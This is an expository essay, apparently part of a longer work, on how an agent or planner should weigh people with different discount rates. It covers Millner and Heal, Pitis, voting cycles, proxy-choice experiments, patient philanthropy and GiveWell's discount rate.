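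Millner and Heal also proved how the weights must then change. If a person starts with weight w and has a yearly discount factor β, their weight in year t must be proportional to w·β^t. By year 50, Bertha's weight is 0.608 and Ada's is 0.0085, so Bertha's view counts about 71 times as much. With these weights, giving each sister 100 units immediately is worth 61.7 and giving each 104 a year later is worth 63.4, so the agent waits, as it planned to. Millner and Heal note that a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues found considerable support for weights that change in this way and rejected a single shared rate.

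*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) reaches the same result for artificial agents. Designers usually train such agents to maximize a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. In the paper's example, an agent gets 0.5 from each day of play, discounted by a factor of 0.5 a day, and 0.3 from each day of work, discounted by a factor of 0.9 a day. Working forever is worth 3, playing forever is worth 1, and playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. It makes the same plan every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the three options.

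Pitis proved that a reward combining objectives with different discount rates must depend on history if the agent is to meet the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, keep to its plans, and be indifferent whenever everyone it serves is indifferent.

The agent needs to remember only one number per person, not everything that has happened. At each step, it multiplies that number by the person's discount factor. For the sisters, the numbers start at 1 and 1, become 0.990 and 0.909 after a year, and reach 0.608 and 0.0085 after fifty. Because both rates are constant, the agent could work these out from its starting date alone. Even if the house, the sisters' preferences and the options are the same in year 50 as in year 0, the agent must take the 100 in year 0 and wait for the 104 in year 50.

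The drawback is that all later decisions are based on the sisters' preferences on the first day. In year 50, Ada still wants her benefits soon, but her preference gets almost no weight. Millner and Heal point out that the agent would get the same weights by valuing each sister's lifetime welfare as it looked on the first day and giving it a constant weight. But Ada would accept that valuation in year 50 only if she thought a benefit fifty years ago mattered 117 times as much as one now. Caplin and Leahy's doubts about the childhood apple apply here too.

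The starting date must also have some moral significance. A trust for the sisters that began fifty years ago and one that began today would require opposite choices between the same 100 and 104. Millner and Heal think that the date of a bequest is a natural starting point, but that successive generations are less likely to accept a fixed starting date. They imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations, whose living citizens decide in each period how much to extract. They predict that each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, since earlier generations are no longer there to object, but they do not defend this practice.

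Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent moves the stored weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step. Suppose the agent tracks Ada's weight relative to Bertha's, and each year sets it to 98% of the updated value plus 2% of the original. Ada's weight then settles at about a fifth of Bertha's, and the agent still waits for the 104 in year 50. With 90% and 10%, Ada's weight settles at 0.58 of Bertha's, and the agent breaks its promise to Bertha. In this case, the agent can therefore give Ada's later views only a little weight without a reversal.

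### Separate accounts

The sisters' disagreement is hard to resolve because they share the house. If the agent were distributing money instead, it could divide the money and let each sister use her own rate. In an example from Millner and Heal, the twins Ada and Bertha are 60, single and equally wealthy when a distant cousin leaves them a fortune. A planner who gives each twin half never needs a combined discount rate and never has to revisit the decision.

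Suppose each sister gets £100,000 and earns 3% a year on what she saves. In a simple model with η at 1 and no allowance for death, Ada spends about £9,100 in the first year and Bertha about £990. Ten years later, Ada has £52,000 left and Bertha has £122,000. A planner who started afresh that day and gave the sisters equal claims would move about £35,000 from Bertha to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Bertha would also have less reason to save if she expected the transfer.

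The sisters might still have to invest jointly, and Gollier and Zeckhauser worked out which rate such a group should use. They assume that the members divide the group's income efficiently at every date and keep to a plan made at the start. The group's rate is then an average of the members' rates, weighted by how well each member tolerates swings in consumption. If Bertha insisted on perfectly steady spending, any change in the group's income would fall on Ada, so only Ada's rate would matter.

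People usually tolerate larger swings when they have more to spend. If so, the group's rate falls over time even if each member's rate is constant, because the impatient members do most of their spending early and leave more of the later spending to the patient ones. In Gollier and Zeckhauser's example of two people with rates of 5% and 20% who hardly mind swings, the group's rate drops steeply from 20% to 5% after about nine years. In the simple model of the twins' inheritance, their joint rate starts at about 9% and falls to about 4.5% by the time they are 90.

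Separate accounts are the best solution when the agent can divide the benefit, because each sister's share can then follow her own discount rate. They don't work for a shared benefit such as a flood wall, since the agent can't build one now for Ada and a better one later for Bertha. Separate accounts also don't settle whether an agent should defer to Ada at all. At 80 she would have about £27,000 left, compared with Bertha's £148,000, and an agent who gave weight to Ada's later self might have held some of her money back.

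### Siding with the most patient person

The agent could also use the lowest rate, 1%, for every shared decision. It would then keep to its plans, and for distant benefits its rate would be almost the same as that of an agent that averaged the sisters' valuations. This works least well over short delays. If the agent waits a year for the 104, Bertha gains 3.0 units by her own valuation and Ada loses 5.5 by hers, but Ada's loss has no effect on the decision. The rate also depends on who is in the group. If someone who discounts at 0.1% moved in, the agent would have to use 0.1% for everyone.

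Feng and Ke give a better reason for using a low rate. Jackson and Yariv require a planner to follow any preference shared by everyone in the present group, whereas Feng and Ke require this only when everyone in every future generation shares it too. Suppose the renovation affected successive generations of the sisters' families. The people alive in year 25 would object to paying the cost of 100, so a planner could refuse the renovation without violating Feng and Ke's requirement. Feng and Ke assume that each generation lives for one period, cares about what later generations consume, and passes on its tastes and its way of discounting. They prove that a planner can then use a constant rate and still give some weight to every person in every generation.

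The range of acceptable rates depends on people's tastes. If everyone has the same momentary utility function, the planner can use any constant rate below that of the least patient person (10% in this example). If people's tastes differ, as they almost always will, and the time horizon is long enough, the planner must use a rate below that of the most patient person (1%).

The reason is that extra weight on a family's later generations can make the planner more patient than the family, but never less patient. If Ada's and Bertha's families enjoy the same things, the extra weight on Ada's descendants can make up the whole difference. If they enjoy different things, the planner has to adjust separately within each family and so be more patient than both.

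Everyone gets some weight, but some people may get very little. A planner who discounts at 5% gives a benefit in a hundred years a weight of 0.0076, while Bertha gives it 0.37, so Bertha's present view can have at most about 2% of the total weight on present views. Feng and Ke also suggest applying their result to one person's later selves instead of later generations. An agent could apply it to the sisters this way, but only by treating each sister's later selves as separate parties, which was the most doubtful step in Caplin and Leahy's argument.

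Sometimes the planners themselves disagree. One official may think society should discount welfare at 1%, while another thinks 10%. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) considers planners who are unsure of their moral judgements and admit that their views may change. He proves that all such planners agree on the long-run discount rate, even if they disagree about how to measure social welfare.

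An earlier version of the paper, Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, explains this with a model of two views. Each planner judges next year's prospects by a mixture of both, so their long-run rates converge, as those of Millner's altruists did. If each planner expects a 1% chance per year of adopting the other's view, both should discount welfare in the distant future at about 1.9% a year, or about 4.6% if the chance is 10%. As the chance approaches zero, the shared rate approaches 1%, the lower of the two views' rates.

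The officials may still disagree about the next few decades. Millner's argument is more convincing for moral judgements than for personal preferences. An official can reasonably doubt whether welfare in 2150 should count for less. But Ada may be sure that she wants the house repaired now, and having a more patient sister gives her no reason to become more patient herself.

### Putting it to a vote

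Majority voting works well for simple choices, such as 100 now or 104 next year. Two sisters who disagree would tie, so suppose their cousin Clara, who discounts at 5%, lives with them. Each person votes to wait only if the benefit grows faster than their own discount rate, so Clara, whose rate is between the sisters' rates, always has the deciding vote. The household acts as if it discounted at 5%, and it doesn't reverse its plans. The main fault of majority voting is that it ignores how much the losing side cares.

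Voting can fail when plans affect several dates. Jackson and Yariv proved that if no majority shares a discount rate and any plan can be proposed, some sets of plans produce a cycle in which each plan loses to another. The renovation and a variant that gives more now and less in year 50 are enough to create a cycle. The table shows how much each person values the plans.

| Change in welfare now, in year 25 and in year 50 | Ada (10%) | Clara (5%) | Bertha (1%) |
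|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renovation: +10, −100, +120 | +1.8 | −9.1 | +5.0 |
| Variant: +15, −100, +80 | +6.5 | −7.6 | −14.3 |

Ada and Bertha vote for the renovation over no change, Ada and Clara for the variant over the renovation, and Bertha and Clara for no change over the variant. Clara no longer decides the outcome, since Ada and Bertha can outvote her together even though they are on opposite sides of her. If the household votes between two plans and then between the winner and the third, whoever chooses the order can get any of the three results, so an agent that sets the order imposes its own preference.

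## How people choose over time for others

Every method of combining Ada's and Bertha's preferences requires knowing each sister's discount rate. An agent would have to either measure those rates or rely on a proxy, someone who chooses on another person's behalf and tries to judge what that person would want. Experiments suggest both approaches are harder than they look.

### Measuring one person's rate

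Researchers usually estimate a person's discount rate by offering a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in the results, with estimates from −6% a year to infinity. Someone with a rate of −6% values a benefit more the later it comes, so 150 units in ten years would be worth about 278 units today. Someone with an infinite rate would give up nothing now for any later benefit. To choose between 100 units now and 150 in ten years, an agent only needs to know whether the beneficiary's rate is above or below about 4.1%, but some published estimates are above that rate and others are below it.

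Estimates of people's discount rates vary partly because people differ and partly because researchers ask different questions. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, studied 267 American adults. The median participant found $16.50 today as good as $19.75 in a week, and $15 today as good as $17.50 in two weeks. Compounded over a year, the one-week answer implies a discount rate of more than a million per cent and the two-week answer about 5,400 per cent, both too high to use in planning a pension.

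These choices are also about money, not welfare. Someone who gets $20 today may spend it next month, so taking it early doesn't show when they would rather enjoy it. Even a patient person has good reason to take the money now if they have a debt at 20% interest.

People may seem impatient because the future is hard to picture. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* (Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, 2024) describes a theory by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which people imagine a later benefit, know that the image is unreliable, and adjust it towards what they would have expected without it. Suppose someone choosing between 100 units now and 150 later would have expected nothing without the image, and gives that expectation and the image equal weight. They will count the later benefit as 75 and take the 100 now. An economist would infer a discount rate of about 7%, although the person has no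 time preference. An agent could help this person more by describing the later benefit clearly than by adopting the 7% rate.

### Deciding when someone else will work

De Oliveira (2020), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, directly tested how people choose for others. The experiment brought 220 students to a laboratory in pairs of friends and required them to return six weeks later. Each student made ten decisions about how to divide dull work between the two sessions for themselves, and ten for someone else. Half the students chose for their friend and half for a stranger in the same session. The work was copying out passages without errors. Students earned $10 at the first session and $55 at the second, however much they copied. The experiment used time rather than money partly because friends could have compensated each other afterwards for choices about money.

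A student who did all the work at once would work for 60 minutes. Each minute put off became R minutes in the later session, so

minutes later = R × (60 − minutes now)

The ten decisions used values of R from 0.5 to 4. Because the work was unpleasant, an impatient person would put it off, so fewer minutes of work now meant more impatience. At the end, a random draw picked one of the 20 decisions for everyone in the session to carry out. All but three students came back.

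Students who knew nothing about the recipient's patience assigned, on average, 2.1 fewer minutes of work to the present for others than for themselves. If each postponed minute adds two later, the recipient works 4.2 minutes more in the second session, a net loss of 2.1 minutes. The difference may be small, but it is a real misjudgement. The recipients belonged to the same group and had made the same decisions for themselves, so the students' average choice for others can be compared with what the recipients wanted.

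In other sessions, the proxy first read how patient the recipient claimed to be. The table compares the minutes of present work that proxies assigned to recipients with the minutes they chose for themselves.

| Recipient | No information | Recipient's stated patience known |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 1.4 fewer | 0.1 more |
| Stranger | 2.8 fewer | 2.5 fewer |

De Oliveira concludes that the proxies meant well but underestimated others' patience. Without information, 34% of students described their friend as less patient than themselves and 22% as more patient. With information, the figures were 29% and 25%. Paternalism is a less likely explanation, because people in a separate survey called putting work off irresponsible, and a paternalist would be unlikely to push others into it.

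The evidence that information corrects the mistake is weaker. The change for friends was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. The sessions without information took place in autumn 2014 and those with it in spring 2016, with a somewhat different mix of students. Oddly, the content of the information seems to have made little difference. Students who called themselves patient did not divide their own work more patiently, and proxies did not choose more patiently for them. Asking beneficiaries how patient they are is easy and sensible, but this experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn much from the answers.

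These students were also not impatient in the usual sense. When postponing a minute of work added exactly one minute later, they chose to do about 39 of the 60 minutes at once. They may have wanted to keep later time free because they were unsure how busy they would be in six weeks. If so, an agent who took their choice for pure time preference would wrongly assign them a negative discount rate.

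### Experiments that find more patience for others

Several experiments suggest that people choose more patiently for others than for themselves. In *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011) scanned people's brains while they chose between sooner and later rewards. When people chose for themselves, an immediate reward produced more activity in brain areas associated with reward. This didn't happen when they chose for someone else, and they also chose more patiently. The scans fit the idea that people feel less temptation on a stranger's behalf, though the lower activity could also mean that they cared less about the outcome.

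Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, varied how close people were to the person they chose for. Seventy undergraduates answered 450 hypothetical questions about whether they, a relative, their best friend or a stranger should accept a sum now or wait up to five years for $1,000. They discounted most steeply for themselves and least steeply for strangers. Their answers for a best friend resembled those for a parent or sibling.

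Other researchers have found little or no difference. De Oliveira reports that Rong and colleagues found in 2019 that people were about as patient with a stranger's money as with their own. De Oliveira gives two conflicting accounts of an earlier study of married couples by the same group, stating in one that it found no difference and listing it in the other among studies that found more patience for others.

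Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, studied present bias. In their experiment, 240 people divided a tedious task, turning words into number codes, between the second week and the third. They decided once in the first week and again in the second, when the earlier batch was due immediately. They assigned themselves 4.9% more tasks on the earlier date when deciding in advance than when the work was due immediately, but assigned another person only 1.2% more. In the model that multiplies everything after the present by β, these choices imply a β of about 0.91 for oneself and 0.97 for others, and the figure for others was not significantly different from 1.

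This supports an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Kölle and Wenner cite, that people hand their car keys to a friend before they start drinking because they expect the friend to resist temptation better. Proxies may also be stricter than the person would be. In *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self*, Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEpps (2023) found that people chose stricter contracts for others than for themselves. These contracts make people pay a penalty if, for instance, they skip a visit to the gym.

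But the difference in present bias did not carry over to choices between one's own work and someone else's. Kölle and Wenner did not find that people promised in the first week to take on more of the work and then went back on it in the second, as we would expect if they felt temptation only for themselves. A person's present bias in choices that affected only one party also did not predict their present bias in choices between their own work and someone else's. An agent therefore can't assume that someone who procrastinates over their own chores will break promises to help.

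The difference between work and money might explain some of the disagreement. In three experiments, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (*The Self–Other Decision Effect in Intertemporal Choice*, 2021) used amounts of time instead of money, and people chose the smaller, sooner option more often for others than for themselves. But the difference between work and money can't be the whole explanation, because Kölle and Wenner also used work.

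### What they would choose and what they should choose

The wording of the question seems to matter more. Ziegler and Tunney asked what the other person *should* accept. O'Connell, Christakou and colleagues asked people to imagine what the other person *would* choose, and got the opposite result (*The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective*, 2013).

In one study, 63 participants each listed people they knew in order of closeness. They then chose between a smaller sum now and £100 after a delay, answering as themselves, as the fourth person on their list and as the forty-third. On a scale where higher scores mean more patience, they averaged 958 as themselves, 850 as the close person and 731 as the distant one. Only the difference between themselves and the distant person was clearly significant. *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats* reports similarly that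 people who answered as they thought a peer would advise made more present-oriented choices than they made for themselves. When they answered as an expert or an entrepreneur, their choices were close to their own.

People seem to think others are impulsive and ought not to be. If so, a proxy who is told only to "choose for Ana" might guess what she wants and choose impatiently, or decide what would be good for her and choose patiently. De Oliveira's proxies behaved as if they were guessing what the other person wanted. An agent who delegates a decision should say whether the proxy is supposed to follow the person's time preferences or correct them.

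O'Connell and colleagues attribute their result to the difficulty of imagining a distant person's feelings. They draw on an older idea that people discount their own future because they don't empathize enough with their future selves. Participants who scored higher on two empathy questionnaires chose more patiently for the distant person, but the correlations were modest (0.22 and 0.31), and even the stronger one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. Empathy scores had no detectable connection with how people chose for themselves, which is a problem for the older idea.

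It is also unclear whether the empathic participants were better proxies, because nobody asked the forty-third person on the list what they would have chosen. The empathic participants may have understood that person better, or they may only have assumed that the person was like themselves. O'Connell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that more empathic people make choices for others that are closer to the choices they make for themselves, which fits either explanation.

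### Careless choices that look like patience

People may also take less care when they choose for a stranger. In 2026, researchers tracked the eye movements of 100 students as they made the same 80 choices between a sooner and a later sum, once for themselves and once for an anonymous stranger. The students chose the later sum 28% of the time for themselves and 37% for the stranger, which looks like greater patience.

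Students were also less consistent when choosing for the stranger than for themselves. The discount rate that best fitted each student's choices failed to predict 16.4% of the choices for oneself and 19.2% of those for the stranger. When choosing for the stranger, students spent less time looking at the options, read slightly less of the information and moved between the figures less systematically.

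Random answers pull the proportion of later choices towards 50%. A student who usually takes the earlier sum will therefore seem more patient after starting to guess, while one who usually waits will seem less patient. If people guess more when choosing for others, this could explain some contradictory findings. Chen and He found in 2014 that people took the later option 24% of the time for themselves and 43% for others. Wang and colleagues found in 2019 that, among people focused on avoiding losses and mistakes, the figure fell from 72% for themselves to 49% for others. The first result suggests that people are more patient for others and the second that they are less patient, but both figures moved towards 50%.

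In the researchers' statistical model, this kind of noise accounted for about two thirds of the gap between 28% and 37%, though they had not planned that analysis in advance. A cruder calculation suggests a smaller effect. If guessing alone had raised the share from 28% to 37%, students would have guessed in about 42% of their choices for the stranger. About 31% of those choices would then have been inconsistent with the students' own original discount rates, compared with the 19% observed. The comparison is rough, because fitting a new rate to careless choices hides some of the carelessness. But a real change in patience can also produce more inconsistency. Someone who always takes the sooner sum can't contradict themselves, but easily could if they became patient enough to find the two sums nearly equal. Noise probably explains part of the extra patience, but how much is unclear.

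In *Other People's Money*, Vlaev, Wallace and colleagues (2017) had 45 students in London make choices about real payments up to 25 weeks away for anonymous participants who were also choosing for them. Even after estimating noise separately from the discount rate, they found that people were less patient with others' money than with their own, especially if their choices for others were noisy. Vlaev and colleagues attribute this to caution. A proxy who doesn't know whether the other person would want to wait may think it safer to take the money now.

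### When helping costs something

In most of these experiments, the person choosing for someone else gave up nothing by picking one date over another. Agranov and colleagues instead had participants weigh a stranger's payment against money for themselves. They first found a sooner and a later payment that each participant valued equally for themselves. They then asked how much money for themselves the participant considered as good as the stranger getting the sooner payment, and did the same for the later payment. A participant who valued the stranger's sooner payment more than the later one was more impatient for the stranger than for themselves.

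The method identified 12% of participants as selfish, because they repeatedly took even a tiny sum for themselves over a payment to the stranger. The rest divided as follows:

| Delay | More impatient for self | Equally impatient | More impatient for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 33% | 42% | 24% |
| 14 days | 28% | 43% | 29% |

The largest group was therefore equally impatient for themselves and for the stranger. But when Agranov and colleagues fitted a model to all the answers, they found a daily discount factor of 0.98 for oneself and 0.95 for the stranger. At those rates, a benefit a week away keeps 87% of its weight for oneself and 70% for the stranger. Both results could be right if the people who were more impatient for the stranger were much more impatient. However, the daily factors also depend on the model's assumption of a constant discount rate, so the simple count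 of people in each group is a safer guide to what a typical person does.

The same people behaved differently when choosing for a stranger cost them nothing. Between 44% and 48% were then more impatient for themselves than for the stranger, and the estimated average discount rates did not differ significantly. These free choices are closer to those of a trustee, who moves a beneficiary's money between dates without gaining or losing any. Costly choices are closer to those of a donor, but the amount a donor will pay for a later benefit depends on how much they care about the recipient as well as on how they think the delay matters.

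It is hard to separate how patient people are on someone else's behalf from how much they value that person's reward. In *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for*, adolescents chose between an immediate reward for themselves and a later one for themselves, a friend or a stranger. They took the immediate reward most often when the later one was for a stranger. But lengthening the delay reduced the later reward's value to them least when it was for a stranger. They may have been more patient on the stranger's behalf, or they may have valued the stranger's reward so little from the start that a longer delay could hardly reduce its value further.

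The evidence is mixed on whether people who are patient with their own money are also patient with other people's. Agranov and colleagues found no relationship between people's patience for themselves and for a stranger. But in an eye-tracking experiment, how often participants chose the later option for themselves correlated at 0.70 with how often they chose it for a stranger. A trustee's own savings are therefore uncertain evidence of how they will manage someone else's money.

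### From how people choose to how an agent should choose

Persson and colleagues distinguish when time preferences do shape policy from when they should. Experiments answer only the first question, but an agent can still use them to check whether it is achieving an aim it already has. If the aim is deference, proxies who postpone more work than the recipients want are making a mistake, and the agent has a reason to ask the recipients directly. If the aim is temporal neutrality, matching the recipients' choices more closely would not be an improvement, because those choices are not the standard.

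Kölle and Wenner's participants showed no clear present bias when they chose for others. An agent who follows O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run standard would see this as a good reason to delegate, while an agent who defers to whatever a person wants at the moment would see it as a failure to understand that person. More data on how proxies choose would not settle this disagreement, because both agents can accept the same data and still disagree about which of a person's preferences a proxy should follow.

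Hare argues for sharing a daughter's preferences on the ground that a parent who fully imagines her situation will want what she wants. The experiments don't refute that moral idea, but they give an agent reason to be careful in using it. O'Connell and colleagues told people to put themselves in another person's place, and most had no way to check what they imagined. A parent who imagines that a daughter is impatient and gives her 100 units now may be overruling her actual preference to wait for the 150.

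An agent can also learn little about later generations from these results. Even the imaginary delays were at most five years, and the recipients were alive throughout, so the experiments don't test Greene's claim that people discount later generations because of social distance.

Inconsistency is the one fault on every view of whose discount rate a proxy should use. If a proxy makes Ana wait on Monday but refuses to let her wait on Tuesday, when the offers are the same and she hasn't changed her mind, then the proxy is not reliably following her preferences, the proxy's own moral judgement or any compromise between them. An agent can reduce this error before settling whose rate to use by writing down a rule for treating delay and checking each decision against it.

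## Giving now or investing to give later

A written rule for treating delay also has to cover money the agent hasn't spent yet. The choice between 100 units now and 150 in ten years involved fixed amounts of welfare, but most agents have money to give, and that money can grow while they wait.

Suppose a donor has $100 for a poor household and can earn 5% a year after inflation. In ten years the fund will hold $163. If the household's income grows by 3% a year and η is 1, a dollar will then do about three quarters as much good as it does today. Giving later therefore does about 121 units of good for every 100 from giving now, so a donor who doesn't discount welfare should wait. But discounted at the household's own rate of 8% a year, the 121 units are worth 56 today, so a donor who defers to the household should give at once.

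In general, waiting is better if the return is higher than the rate from Ramsey's formula, which adds an allowance for rising incomes to the agent's discount rate for welfare. In this example, the donor should wait if they discount welfare at less than about 1.9% a year. A donor who uses the household's 8% would need a return of more than 11% to justify waiting.

### When everyone can borrow and lend

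An agent can ignore people's time preferences and look only at the interest rate in one situation, when markets are complete, meaning that everyone can trade freely across all dates and insure against every risk. *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2023) starts from this case.

Suppose two sisters, Ada and Bertha, can both borrow and save at 3%. Ada discounts future welfare at 10% a year, so she spends early and her spending falls by about 6% a year. She gives next year's welfare a weight of 0.909, but because she will be poorer then, an extra pound will do her about 7% more good than it would today. Bertha discounts future welfare at 1% a year and lets her spending rise by about 2% a year. She gives next year's welfare a weight of 0.990, but because she will be richer then, an extra pound will do her about 2% less good. Adjusting each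 sister's weight for the change in how much good a pound does gives 0.971, or 1/1.03, in both cases, so both value an extra £103 next year as much as an extra £100 today.

If two sisters can both borrow and save at 3%, each will end up valuing £100 today the same as £103 next year. A sister who valued the £100 more would keep borrowing until she valued the two equally. An agent can therefore use 3% for both sisters without measuring how impatient either one is. A small, safe project that costs £100 and pays £104 next year can make both of them better off, while one that pays £102 does worse than a savings account.

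The agent might still want to help Bertha, even at a poor return, because it thinks she has too little. It could take £100 from Ada now, put it into the project and give Bertha £102 next year. But Ada would be just as willing to pay £103 next year as £100 today. If the agent waits and then moves £103 from Ada to Bertha, Ada is no worse off and Bertha gets an extra pound. Throughout their survey, whenever a project with a low return seems worthwhile because of whom it helps, Caplin and Leahy ask whether a direct transfer would help the same people more.

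### Who is missing from the market

Interest rates reflect only the preferences of people who take part in the market. Caplin and Leahy consider three groups who don't take part or can't do so fully.

The appropriate rate is higher when some of the people the agent acts for can't borrow. Caplin and Leahy illustrate this with an example from Iván Werning in which nobody may borrow, so nobody can lend either. Suppose everyone earns either £40,000 or £20,000, has a 5% chance each year of switching to the other income, and gives next year's welfare a weight of 0.95. With η at 1, the interest rate has to fall to about 0.25% for the high earners to stop trying to save. The low earners would need a return of about 8% to give up any spending this year. The market rate therefore matches only the high earners' discount rate, although everyone has the same time preference.

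An agent who must spread a project's costs across everybody should therefore demand more than the market return. A government can often avoid spreading the costs this way by selling bonds, since only people with money to spare will buy them. If it borrows £100 at 3% for a project that pays £150 in ten years, it owes the bondholders £134 and can give the other £16 to people who couldn't borrow. They gain without giving up anything in the years when they were short of money.

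Giving weight to future generations lowers the discount rate, because they would rather have resources later, when they will be alive. But Caplin and Leahy think a government can usually help them more through transfers than through low-return projects. If the market return is 4%, for example, a project that turns £100 today into £328 in sixty years returns only 2%. Instead, the government could ask people who are young today to pay £324 in thirty years to those who are young then, which at 4% would cost the payers no more than £100 now. Thirty years after that, the recipients, by then old, would pay £1,052 to the next generation of young people, which would leave the recipients no worse off over their lives. The last group would get £1,052 instead of £328.

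The argument also applies to parents who care about their children. When generations overlap, a planner can move money from parent to child instead of accepting low returns. Farhi and Werning's planner, who counts children both directly and through their parents, seems to have a reason to accept low returns, but generations in their model never overlap.

The arithmetic is right, but the plan depends on future governments. People alive today pay nothing for thirty years and may then vote not to pay. Caplin and Leahy accept that a government that can't bind its successors might choose a project to lock in the benefit. They also accept that transfers can be costly, but point out that directing a project's benefits to the right people costs something too. Each transfer also goes from the old to the young, and Eden found that transfers in this direction are very hard on people who are already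 old when the policy begins.

In *Discounting the Distant Future*, Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023) object more generally to using market rates. Doing so assumes that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers, but people harmed by climate change in two centuries are very unlikely to receive any compensation. Markets for bonds and similar assets also reach only a few decades ahead, so an official who wants a rate for the year 2200 has to extrapolate. Heal and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5% of specialists thought market data alone were enough for choosing a long-run rate.

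The third missing group is people's own later selves. Counting them also lowers the rate, and here no transfer can replace the project, because only saving can move money between a person at 30 and the same person at 70. Suppose someone discounts both the future and the past at 2% a year, and the market return is 4%. The younger self will give up £100 only for at least £148 in ten years. The older self, looking back, would be glad of the sacrifice even if it had returned only the £100. A government that gives the older self any weight will accept some returns below 4%, at the younger self's expense. Caplin and Leahy regard this as the most robust argument for a rate below the market's. The transfer argument does not defeat it, but their argument still requires treating a person's later view as a separate claim, and the doubts about Caplin and Leahy's earlier work apply to that too.

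Present bias strengthens the case. A person who expects to raid their savings may want the money kept where they can't reach it, even at a lower return, in which case the younger self gains too.

Caplin and Leahy add that donors often want future people to remember them well. If spending £100 on a library gives a donor satisfaction worth £20, then at a market rate of 4% the donor will accept a library that returns only about £83 next year. This explains why alumni pay for buildings. But it is a poor reason for an agent to accept low returns on someone else's behalf, because the library's users don't share the donor's satisfaction and get £83 of benefit instead of £104.

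### A patient donor and impatient recipients

If interest rates are high partly because ordinary investors are impatient, a more patient donor can take advantage of them by investing now and giving more later. The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for this approach, called patient philanthropy. Much of his case depends on how other funders behave. If an impatient foundation will pay for a clinic's first ten years anyway, a patient donor's money may do the most good from the eleventh year on.

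Dickens (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, tried to measure investors' impatience, which a patient donor could profit from. In 16 countries since 1870, the median return on a mix of shares, bonds and housing was about 5.4% a year, while national income grew by about 3.1%. Part of that return compensates investors for expecting to be richer later, and the size of that part depends on η. The median country's figures imply that investors discount at 2.2% if η is 1, at 0.9% if it is 1.5, and at slightly below zero if it is 2. In the last case, a patient donor would have no impatience to exploit. The method also assumes that spending rises and falls with investment returns, but their correlation in these data was only 0.14.

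Dickens concluded that the donor's rate can't be reliably inferred from markets. But under some conditions, donors don't need an exact figure, as long as they know that they discount less than ordinary investors do.

Even a donor with no pure time preference has reasons to discount. Dickens lists three: the risk of a global catastrophe, of the fund being seized, and of "value drift", meaning that the donor or their successors stop caring about the cause. Ordinary investors needn't worry about value drift, because they can spend the money on whatever they want by then. They do have a reason to discount for their own death, which an altruist can largely ignore if someone else will carry on giving.

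These risks can easily outweigh the gain from waiting. In the example of the $100 gift, waiting ten years raised the good done from 100 to 121. If the fund has a 3% chance each year of being lost or diverted, the expected figure falls to 89. At 10% a year, a rate of value drift that Dickens uses for comparison, it falls to 42. A legally binding trust could reduce this risk, but it would tie future trustees to a cause that may no longer need the money.

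Diminishing returns limit how long a donor should wait, even if the fund is safe. Suppose a donor has $1,000 for someone who lives on $1,000 a year, and that a person equally poor will always be there to receive it. With η at 1 and a 5% return, the fund grows to about $11,500 in fifty years, but the recipient gains only 3.6 times as much welfare as from $1,000 today. Each further year of waiting raises the gain by a smaller percentage. A donor who discounts welfare at 1% a year should therefore give after about 100 years, and one who discounts at 2% after about 42. If the discount rate is above about 3.6%, the donor should give immediately.

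This limit is weaker for a donor who can divide the money, because $11,500 could help eleven people instead of one. A small fund in a world with many poor people hardly faces diminishing returns. But poor people's incomes rise and the most effective uses of money run out, which stops the fund from waiting forever like Freeman's machine.

Recipients can also undo the donor's timing. Suppose the donor promises a household $163 in ten years instead of $100 now. If the household can borrow at 5%, it can borrow $100 today and repay the loan with the gift, so the delay makes no difference. A household that is already saving can do much the same by saving less. Parents who expect a fund to help their children can leave them smaller inheritances.

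The donor's timing therefore matters most when the recipient can't borrow or doesn't know that the gift is coming. A household whose only lender charges 20% could borrow only $26 today against the promised $163. But people who can't borrow are also the ones a delay harms most, as with the low earners in Werning's example.

The household may also have a better investment than the donor does. If it owes money at 20%, using $100 to repay the debt saves it about $619 over ten years, far more than the $163 in the donor's fund. In that case even a donor with a zero discount rate should give now, because patience is a reason to seek the highest return, and here the recipient can get it.

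Waiting is easiest to defend when the later recipients are different people. If a donor withholds money from an impatient household to give it more later, the donor overrules that household's preference for having the money now. Helping Ben in ten years instead of Ana now doesn't overrule anyone's preferences about their own life, though Ana still gets no help.

### How GiveWell builds its rate

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to compare programmes that help people at different times. In 2023 it commissioned the research group Rethink Priorities to review its discount rate, which was then 4.0% a year. Rethink Priorities recommended 4.3%.

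| Component | GiveWell's rate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0% | 0% |
| Recipients' rising incomes | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Uncertainty | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Compounding benefits | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Total | 4.0% | 4.3% |

The allowance for uncertainty covers political instability, catastrophe and economic changes that might stop a benefit from arriving. The last component reflects advantages of getting help early, other than income, that lead to further benefits. Rethink Priorities had little confidence in either figure and kept them mainly because it had no strong reason to change them. GiveWell discounted health benefits by only the 1.4% for uncertainty.

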